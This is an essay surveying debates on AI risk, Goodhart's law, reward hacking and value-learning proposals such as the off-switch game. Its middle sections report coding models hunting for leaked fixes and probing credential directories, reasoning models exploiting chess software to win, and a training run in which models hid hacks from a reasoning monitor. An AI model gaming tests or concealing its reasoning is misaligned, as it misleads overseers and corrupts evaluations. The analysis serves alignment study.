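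The core of the argument is a regress. To solve a problem by search, a system needs a defined set of possible solutions. To define that set, it has to identify which aspects of the situation are relevant. But if it treats that as another problem to solve by search, it needs another defined set, and so on. Organisms avoid this regress because they have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things matter to them. Even a bacterium can distinguish nutrients from toxins.

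The bacterium example better supports the opposing view. Natural selection gave the bacterium a mechanism that responds to some chemicals and not others, so it doesn't have to work out what is relevant, and the regress ends there. Training can end the regress for a neural network in the same way, by making the network respond to some features of its input and ignore others. Jaeger would answer that nothing matters to the network because it isn't alive. This may be a good reason to deny that the network is an agent in the biological sense, but it doesn't show which tasks the network will fail at.

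Jaeger's claims about performance have fared poorly. Jaeger holds that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity and that a purely formal system has no room for double meanings, but the chatbot in the example of the family dog's farm handles a double meaning rather tactfully.

Heylighen accepts that language models handle relevance well and turns the frame problem against strict utility maximisers instead. The argument runs as follows:

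- A strict maximiser has to judge every possible course of action by its effect on a single utility function.
- The number of courses of action grows exponentially with their length. A chess game with 30 options at each of 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe.
- No physically possible computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more options than chess.
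- People and language models avoid this search because many different values, evolved or learned, direct them to a few plausible next steps.

Heylighen applies this to a paperclip maximiser that tries to eliminate every obstacle to its plans. It would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then how its countermeasures interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust. Because the list never ends, he considers it astronomically unlikely that such a machine could threaten humanity.

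Chess is an awkward example for this argument. Programs whose only goal is winning play it far better than any person, and they examine nowhere near 4 × 10^88 sequences because they look at a few promising moves and estimate the value of the resulting positions. Heylighen acknowledges such shortcuts but considers them too specific to one kind of problem. Language models weaken that reply, since they have learned to find plausible next steps in almost any field. An engineer could have a language model propose ten plans for making paperclips and use a utility function to pick the one with the highest score, which would reduce the search from 10^88 plans to ten.

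The argument shows that nobody can build an exact maximiser for the real world, a conclusion Bales also reached by considering how much computation one would need. It doesn't show that an approximate maximiser would be harmless. A machine doesn't need a complete list of threats to stop hurricanes from interfering with a factory, any more than a human factory owner does.

Heylighen also warns that forcing a system to maximise one measure would encourage it to find loopholes in that measure. A machine stuck in an endless search couldn't find them, so the paper predicts two different kinds of failure. Both predictions can hold if loopholes are usually easy to find, while plans to take over the world are long and complicated. That is plausible for a weak system but less so for one that plans well.

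### Stepping outside the chessboard

The chess program that leaves its board is also central to a dispute about the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

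They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon think a single meaning won't work because working within a frame differs from stepping outside it. A chess program deals only with the 8 × 8 board. To become a threat, it would have to step outside the frame of chess and work out that it could win more often with more computing power, or by killing its opponents. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

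Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. The standard argument assumes that it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They argue that a system must be able to leave its frame to be an existential threat, and that a system able to do so should also be able to reflect on its goal and change it. They still think instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

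Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could consider any thought that a person could, but it might not accept or act on it. When deciding whether another goal is better than winning at Go, it would still judge by the standard of winning at Go. By that standard, changing its goal would usually be a mistake.

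Häggström describes a case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. In return, the more powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser accepts because this leads to more paperclips. It reflects on its goal, but does so to further that goal. Häggström therefore regards its usual refusal to change as steadfastness, not as an inability to think outside the box.

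Häggström has the stronger argument, because Müller and Cannon treat two kinds of widening as one. When a system learns about power stations and bribes, it widens its model and gains new means to its goal, but the goal stays the same, as it does in Omohundro's two-part agent.

Häggström points out some of the reply's limits. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would abandon paperclips if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts this combination but can't rule it out, and he admits that assuming a stable goal from the start is somewhat circular. The reply also assumes that the system has a definite final goal. A language model whose preferences shift between a school essay and a news article may have no single standard by which to reject a change.

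### Helpless, or competent at the wrong thing

The table shows where each of these arguments places the frame and what it predicts when a system meets something beyond it.

| Argument | What the frame limits | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Jebari and Lundborg, on AlphaZero | The system's desires | It never takes up the task |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Every model that a computer can run | It is helpless |
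| Jaeger | Everything an algorithm has access to | It depends on people to define the problem |
| Heylighen, on strict maximisers | The values that guide the search | It gets lost in the search, or exploits loopholes |
| Müller and Cannon, on instrumental AI | The problem the system can consider | It stays within the task, but can do damage if people design or use it badly |
| Häggström | The final goal only | It is competent at the wrong thing |

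The prediction of helplessness fits thermostats, chess programs and the chatbots of 2021, whose models of the world were as narrow as their goals. It fits the agents of 2026 much less well, because training on human text has given them broad models of the world. If an engineer gives such an agent a narrow formal goal, Häggström's prediction is the relevant one.

A single system can also move from one kind of failure to the other. Jebari and Lundborg describe an imaginary machine called Iron Ore AI, whose goal is to produce pig iron from iron ore. At first it knows so little that it seems harmless, and its creators take it for a specialised tool. Its goal stays the same as it learns more, but it discovers that there is ore under people's homes, that the best way to get the ore is to remove the homes, and that the residents will object.

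Jebari and Lundborg consider it reckless to build such a machine but unlikely that anyone would do so by mistake, since existing machines have much narrower instructions than people imagine. That view was reasonable for robot vacuum cleaners, but it is less reassuring now that developers deliberately build agents to handle whatever task a user describes, because a user can give such an agent a goal like Iron Ore AI's just by typing it.

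## How optimisation exploits what a formal objective leaves out

Iron Ore AI and the coffee robot that ruins the carpet fail in the same way. Each is good at pursuing its formal objective and sacrifices something the objective leaves out.

The damage to homes and carpets comes from optimisation itself, not from any hostility in either machine. Some of the conditions that produce it are simple enough to work out on paper.

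### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Landgrebe and Smith credit Marilyn Strathern with the familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Heylighen gives the example of scientists whose employers judge them by how many papers they publish. They publish more, but many of the papers are redundant or preliminary.

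A proxy is a measurable objective that stands in for what someone wants. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants of Goodhart's law that the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. Suppose a chain of cafés pays its managers according to their average customer rating, as a proxy for good coffee:

- Regressional: ratings depend partly on luck, so the café with this month's top rating was probably lucky and will do worse next month.
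- Extremal: ratings track quality among ordinary cafés, but a perfect average usually means that a café has only three reviews.
- Causal: good coffee leads to good ratings, but a manager who gives free cake to anyone who leaves five stars raises the rating without improving the coffee.
- Adversarial: a manager who wants the bonus writes fake reviews.

Only the adversarial variant needs someone who is trying to cheat.

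### Ten units to divide

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse proxies that omit some of the things a person cares about. A small example shows how their model works. Suppose a person has 10 units of a resource to divide between x and y, and values the result at:

U = √x + √y

The best split is 5 units each, which gives a utility of 4.47. If the person tells a machine to maximise √x alone, it puts all 10 units into x, and the utility is only 3.16. The machine takes resources away from y because they are useful for x and its objective gives y no weight.

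The damage takes time to appear. The table shows what happens if the machine starts with 2 units in x and gradually moves the rest there.

| x | y | Proxy, √x | True utility, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Up to the halfway point, the proxy and the true utility rise together, so someone who checked the machine's work then would conclude that the proxy was good. Moving the last 2 units raises the proxy by 0.33 but lowers the person's true utility by 1.08.

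In the general model, the world has several attributes. The person wants more of each, but a physical constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the room this leaves under the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not have settled.

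This result doesn't imply that the final state is bad. If the person's utility were 2x + y, putting everything into x would be best. The final state is bad here because the square roots give diminishing returns, so the tenth unit of x adds only 0.16 to the person's utility, while the first unit of y adds 1.

How much harm the machine can do depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. In the example, y can't go below 0, so the person's utility never falls below 3.16. Some things have a much lower floor, such as a bank balance that can go into debt. Suppose a person's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), with x and y still adding up to 10. An even split gives −0.01. If the machine can push y down to −5 to raise x to 15, the utility is −148, and if it can push y down to −10, the utility is about −22,000. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general conditions under which optimising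 a fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

The model assumes that the machine keeps optimising until any further gain in one thing requires a loss in another. Before then, it can often improve several things at once. A robot that learns to hold a cup steady delivers more coffee and spills less on the carpet, even if the carpet isn't in its objective. So the theorems describe where the process ends but reveal little about how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can keep gaining if the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. The person can also keep gaining by revising the proxy regularly, provided that the machine doesn't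 waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react.

Putting too much into an objective can also cause harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that reward reaching the goal but also give a small reward for a step towards it. Suppose the coffee robot earns 1 for each delivery, and its designer adds 0.05 for every second it holds a full cup, because full cups usually lead to deliveries. If a round trip takes 100 seconds, 20 of them with a full cup, the robot earns 2 per trip, or 0.02 a second. It can earn 0.05 a second by filling one cup and standing still with it.

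### How much optimisation is too much?

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a proxy looks sound until someone relies on it heavily. A language model answers a question in one of three ways. The table shows the probability of each answer, its true quality, and the score a flawed reward model assigns it.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score |
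|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but misjudges an answer so rare that a spot check would probably miss it. Suppose the developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With one answer, the average quality is 0.74. With five, the average quality of the kept answer rises to 0.84, because the good answer usually turns up and the hack usually doesn't. It falls to 0.73 with 20 answers and 0.47 with 100, when there is an 87% chance that at least one is the hack. The average score of the kept answer keeps rising, from 0.55 to 0.64.

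Training has a similar effect to generating more answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data and whose scores depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They draw on recent mathematical work about the error in a proxy, meaning the difference between the proxy score and the true value. The outcome depends largely on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme true values:

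- In the benign regime, true values have the heavier tail, and more optimisation keeps helping.
- In the weak regime, the highest scores consist almost entirely of error, and more optimisation achieves nothing.
- In the strong regime, more optimisation makes the true value worse, as it does in the ten-unit example once x passes 5.

Maier and colleagues consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have so many dimensions along which errors can grow. They add that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation starts to do harm, since that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting model size.

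The claim about the default is the weakest part of the argument. Errors that can grow in many directions needn't be larger than the real differences in quality, and the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. The proposed limit also faces the problem it is meant to solve, because developers can't leave a margin before a point they can't locate. They can, however, look for the point during training by having people carefully grade a small sample of outputs at each stage. They will then see true quality level off while the score keeps rising. This works as long as the graders can recognise a bad output, which becomes harder as the outputs become more sophisticated.

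Maier and colleagues also discuss an error that remains even if the objective is perfect. Training never produces a system that satisfies its objective exactly, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are all limited. For example, a network trained to recognise insects may learn to associate them with leaves, and then fail when an insect appears against an unusual background.

### Can an incomplete proxy be safe?

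A designer might hope to find a proxy that leaves things out but never leads the system astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this idea an exact meaning. Let J be the expected total reward of a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

If there is no such pair, a change that improves the proxy score can never make things worse.

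In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms and gives up at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

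But that safety depends on the robot following a fixed plan. A robot that always cleans just the attic gets an average proxy score of 1, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten gets 0.9. The owner values their work at 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the less useful robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score.

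The idea behind the proof is easiest to see for systems that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. If a useful proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both the proxy and the true reward, and some policy is worst by both. Both measures can be rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. If another policy then scored 0.4 on the proxy but 0.7 on the true reward, a system that followed the best policy with probability 0.55 and the worst one otherwise would score 0.55 on both. That is higher than the other policy's score on the proxy but lower than its score on the true reward, so the proxy would be hackable. A useful proxy can therefore be unhackable only if every policy gets the same score on both rescaled measures.

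This counts against giving a powerful system a narrow goal. The coffee function is a proxy for everything the user cares about, and it is hackable because it doesn't rank all policies as the user would. The same is true of any reward for a single task.

However, the definition is very strict, because one wrongly ordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no realistic search would find it. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would rank doing so below washing dishes. They also prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, some useful proxy is unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety for incomplete proxies, but it doesn't predict how often they will cause harm. In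 2022 Skalse and colleagues could still write that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care.

### Coding models that look for the answer

Programming has since become the best place to observe reward hacking. To build a training task, developers take an old version of a software project, a description of a bug, and a set of hidden tests that fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterwards. A model that makes the tests pass earns the reward. Developers want the model to work out a fix itself, but the project's files may still contain the fix that somebody wrote years ago.

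Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran each model three times on each task. Gui had removed every later version of the code and cut off the network, so there was no answer to find. Nearly all the models looked for one anyway. They searched at three levels:

- They looked for later changes on the project's other branches, or tried to download them.
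- They searched the raw storage of git, the program that records a project's history, for changes that no branch pointed to any more.
- They searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests.

While working on a bug in the Linux kernel, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was probably being tested on a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. It searched git's storage, tried to reach the kernel's website and looked through cached software packages before making its own plan. GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that a fix for its bug existed and tried to download it. After confirming that the download had failed, it analysed the code to work out a solution.

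Difficulty seems to trigger hacking. All but two tasks drew hacking attempts from at least one model, and those two were among the easiest: correcting a malformed email address and adding a label to a file format. By Gui's definition, Claude Opus 4.8 did not hack on any of the 20 tasks.

Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. The comparison supports a cause in training, since all nine models had the same tools and instructions but behaved differently. But Gui didn't have access to the models' training, so the evidence that leaks were the cause is indirect.

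How much of this is cheating is also debatable. A programmer with a real bug would sensibly download a fix that someone had already written. Doing so defeats the purpose here only because the task is a test. Gui cites earlier audits in which naming the forbidden sources in the prompt reduced attempts to use them, which suggests that some of the behaviour comes from instructions that don't state which means are allowed. Other steps are harder to excuse, such as when one model in the study inspected directories where computers store passwords and keys.

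Leaked answers can have a large effect on scores. Gui reports that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, found that one frontier model had retrieved the existing fix in most of the tasks it solved. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web. In 2025 the research organisation METR had already found models copying answers from the programs that graded them.

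Maier and colleagues cite a similar case in chess. When researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 to beat a strong chess program, the models often exploited flaws in the software to register a win after inferring that they couldn't win by legal play. Müller and Cannon thought that a system able to step outside the frame of chess should also be able to reconsider its goal. These models stepped outside it but kept trying to win, which is closer to what Häggström expected.

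### A penalty on written reasoning

If a model writes down its reasoning before it answers, developers can read the reasoning and look for signs of hacking. An obvious next step is to penalise the model whenever such signs appear. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty of this kind reached the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

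- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the course of training.
- Words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning.
- At the start, the reasoning didn't mention 11.2% of the hacks. By the end, it didn't mention 36.4% of them.

If the first figure is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would therefore have seen hacking fall by a tenth when it had risen by a quarter, and a search for suspicious words would have shown a much larger fall.

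In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. This is one small run, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. But the mechanism is again Goodhart's law, since mentions of hacking stopped being a useful measure of hacking once training targeted them.

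### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal goals work best in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, so a system rewarded for proofs that pass can't earn the reward with a persuasive but faulty argument. Proof checkers confirmed AI proofs of major open problems in 2026. The forum user mlogan observed, in discussing the coffee function, that a goal about a formal system is easy to state formally.

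A proof checker can't verify whether a formal statement means what people intended. Erdős problem 124, one of many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, is an example. It asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power of each base at most once. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version in Lean that allowed the zeroth power, so each base also supplied a 1. Erdős had left a condition out of some printed versions of the problem. The proof was correct, but mathematicians soon noticed that it didn't settle a harder version, which allows only higher powers.

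Mistakes of this kind matter more when a system works through a long list of problems, because the flawed statements are often the easiest to prove. Suppose 1,000 open problems have been turned into formal statements, and 50 of these contain a slip that makes them easy. If the system proves 80% of the flawed statements and 2% of the faithful ones, it will prove 40 flawed statements and 19 faithful ones. About two-thirds of its apparent successes will be misleading, although only 5% of the statements were flawed. Unusually for a problem of this type, it shrinks as the system becomes more capable. If the system can prove half of the faithful statements, it will prove 475 of them, and the flawed ones will be a small minority of its results.

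People can also check a theorem's statement far more easily than its proof. The proof may run to thousands of lines, but the statement and the definitions it uses may fit on a page or two, and many experts will read them if the problem is famous.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Program tests are less reliable than proof checkers because they run a program on only a limited number of cases. Gui's models tried to pass such tests without doing the intended work. Tests can also fail a program that does everything the task required.

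SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that people had checked by hand, was for a time the standard measure of AI's ability to fix software. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting results on it. Landgrebe and Smith describe the audit behind this decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected programs that worked correctly. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

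The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which its model had trouble with and which are likely to include flawed ones. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If a correct program would fail all 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best systems were already reporting scores near 80%, so there was little room left for real improvement. A model could still gain by remembering the official solution, including any arbitrary details the tests required, so a higher score near the top of the scale could reflect better memory rather than better programming.

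If developers train a model on problems like these, the flaws affect what it learns as well as how it scores. The model gets no reward for a correct program that the tests wrongly reject, but full reward for finding and copying the official solution.

### Work that no program can check

Business plans, essays and medical advice can't be checked the way a formal proof can, so people or other models have to score them, and both are easier to mislead than a proof checker. Landgrebe and Smith review evidence that language models used as judges favour longer answers and are influenced by citations and formatting, whether or not the answer is correct. A system rewarded by such a judge can improve its score by writing more and adding references.

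Human ratings have weaknesses too. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study which found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. This inflates the published score even if the voters are fair. If ten versions are equally good and luck shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high.

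The difference between the two kinds of task also affects how quickly AI improves at each. Gui notes that training on tasks with automatic tests is easy to expand because it needs no human judgement. A developer can have a model attempt millions of programming problems overnight, but can't get careful expert opinions on millions of business plans. We should therefore expect AI to be further ahead in mathematics and programming than in work that only people can assess, and expect strong results in those fields to be a poor guide to how well it does such work.

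The same division exists within a single task. Tests can check whether a program gives the right output, but not whether the next programmer will understand it or whether it fits the rest of the system. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* reports a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must put too little effort into the qualities those measurements omit. Landgrebe and Smith report that, in practice, code from language models raises maintenance costs and too often causes outages when nobody reviews it carefully.

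## Alignment proposals that assume a stable utility function

A designer who can't write down everything people care about may still assume that a complete utility function exists, and try to make a machine pursue it. Some alignment proposals describe a process that would produce the function, and others have the machine infer it from what people do. Either approach could avoid using a proxy that omits some of what people care about, provided that there is a definite utility function to find.

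### Defining values by what people would decide

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes agree. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reviewed evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommended theories that define value by people's idealised preferences. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version for a single person:

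U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be after an idealised process of reflection

Someone can write this line without knowing what U is, which is why Bostrom calls the approach "indirect normativity". But the line is in English, and most of the difficulty lies in defining "idealised". Someone who reads utilitarian arguments before religious ones may end up with different values from someone who reads them in the opposite order, and the definition doesn't specify which order is better. Yudkowsky's version also needs different people's idealised values to agree. If they don't, the AI has little to act on unless somebody writes a rule for combining them.

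Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replaced the English with mathematics. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, called the result the first precise goal, to his knowledge, that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not consider it an adequate solution. The definition works roughly like this:

1. Take detailed measurements of a person's brain, and search for a simple program that reproduces them. This program stands in for the person.
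2. Put the simulated person in a hypothetical environment with an unlimited computer and as much time as they need.
3. Let them output a number. That number is the AI's utility, and the AI tries to make it as high as possible.

The AI's actions can affect the number because the simulated person may use the computer to model the real world, including the AI, and score what happens there.

No real machine could run this process, so the AI has to reason about what the process would output. We expect, for instance, that the simulated person would give a low score to a world full of torture, and an AI that reasons as well as we do should expect the same.

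A commenter in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, objected with a variation on step 1. In this version, the designers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain measurements, a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The definition could still begin with a brute-force search for the measurements that match the hash, so it would pick out the same utility function. But an AI that can't break the hash couldn't learn anything about the person from the definition. A formula can therefore determine the utility of every outcome without giving a machine any usable guidance.

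Christiano hoped the AI would realise it could watch people or ask them. Doing so might make even the hashed version work, if the AI could figure out that the code came from a human brain. The designers would then be relying on the AI's judgement about people as well as on the formula.

Other commenters worried that decades alone with an infinitely powerful computer might drive the simulated person mad, or tempt them to procrastinate in a world of artificial pleasures. Christiano expected the person to begin by building a pleasant environment and a community of simulated colleagues. But he conceded that the person's values might change along the way, for example if they discovered that they were hypothetical and started to care more about hypothetical people.

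### Leake's question-and-answer goal

Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), defines an AI's goal without needing a brain scan. Leake and Persson write it out mathematically in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. Someone stores a file containing a question on a real computer, and later stores an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions. A formal procedure interprets this hypothetical answer as a function that scores each available action between 0 and 1.

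The hard part is identifying the file without words like "computer" or "person". Leake and Persson consider every universe that a program could generate, giving more weight to simpler ones. Within each universe, they search for pairs of programs, one that extracts the file from a complete description of the world and one that replaces it with a different file. They give more weight to short, fast programs. A very long digital signature helps distinguish the real answer from other data.

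Any error in this search changes the goal. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If a pair of programs that finds the wrong file is 20 bits shorter than the pair that finds the right one, it gets about a million times as much weight. Leake and Persson try to prevent attackers from planting such files by favouring the matches that are closest in time. But they specify some components only as lists of requirements and mark some definitions as tentative. They also assume there is a program that can take any scoring function and find an action with a high expected score. Today's language models don't accept goals in that form.

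Even so, Christiano's definition and QACI are relevant to the dispute over Bostrom's programmer because both are almost entirely symbolic, as premise 3 requires, yet neither defines happiness. Both also reduce the risk of an ontological crisis, since a file of known length is easier to find in a new model of physics than "a good life". But the person who answers the question still has to know what a good life is, or be able to work it out.

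Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose current plans still need a target of this kind. An ARC researcher's overview of its work describes a method for estimating how often a trained model would fail catastrophically. Developers could use these estimates to train the failures away. The method requires a mathematically well-defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, even if the function is too slow to run. The researcher calls defining this function the most neglected part of the agenda. The version he finds most plausible is more modest than a committee of great minds. In it, the AI keeps users safe, helps them learn, and defers to their future selves on hard questions. He points out that the AI must then improve the world in ways the user would eventually judge to be good, without influencing that judgement.

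### Inferring values from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The designers specify how rewards lead to behaviour, but not the reward itself. They often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close in reward. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, except that the difference in reward is divided by β, a measure of how noisy the choices are.

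Suppose a woman who wants to give up coffee still orders it on nine days out of ten. A machine that assumes β = 1 will infer that coffee is worth about 2.2 more to her than going without, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. Watching her for ten years would make the machine more certain of this estimate without making it more accurate, because the formula allows only for random mistakes and hers is systematic.

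A designer might reply that the machine should learn how people go wrong at the same time as it learns what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The machine sees only the resulting policy, p(R). All of these explanations fit the woman's behaviour perfectly:

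- She likes coffee and is good at getting what she likes.
- She dislikes coffee and reliably does the opposite of what would be best for her.
- She has no preferences, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

More observations can't show which explanation of a person's behaviour is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the explanations all predict the same behaviour. Optimising for the wrong one can cause a large loss. Whatever the machine does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

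Scientists normally choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. That fails here too. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

We can explain a person's behaviour as maximising one reward function or as minimising its negative. The programs for these two explanations differ only slightly in length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

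Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanations we would find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones, because a realistic account of a person has to include their biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and the planner would have to reproduce that difference. This claim about complexity is a conjecture with qualitative support, and the result about opposite values doesn't depend on it.

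Machines may still be able to learn what people want. People infer one another's preferences all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. A designer could supply some of these assumptions, such as "when people say they regret a choice, it usually went against their preferences". A language model can find millions of statements of regret in its training text. But value learning still needs some specification in advance, because someone has to decide that the model should treat these statements as evidence about values and not as one more thing people do.

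A machine that asks people questions can also influence their answers. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) notes that a sufficiently advanced agent could, for example, wait until people are tired, use leading questions, or choose whom to ask. It could also exploit the trolley problem, in which people are more willing to pull a lever that diverts a train towards one person than to push that person in front of it. An agent seeking permission to sacrifice someone could therefore ask about the lever rather than the push.

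In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the assumption behind all these methods. They argue that preferences don't capture the full content of human values, and that treating rationality as preference satisfaction is open to dispute. If they are right, a machine with perfect data and the correct planner could still end up with a poor summary of what people value.

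### Assistance games and the off switch

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which are uncertain what those preferences are. The formal version is an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot both receive the human's utility as their payoff, but the robot doesn't know the utility function. Its designers give it an initial probability distribution over possible functions, which it updates by observing the human.

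*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot has a plan and can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12 to the human, who knows which. The expected values are:

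Acting: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1

Switching off: 0

Deferring: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot defers because the human will stop the plan exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot that ignored what it could learn from the human would act on the plan's average value, −1, and switch itself off.

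The proof assumes that the human has a definite utility for the plan and acts on it. We can relax the second half of this assumption by letting the human make the wrong choice with probability e:

Deferring: 0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × (−12) × e = 5 − 11e

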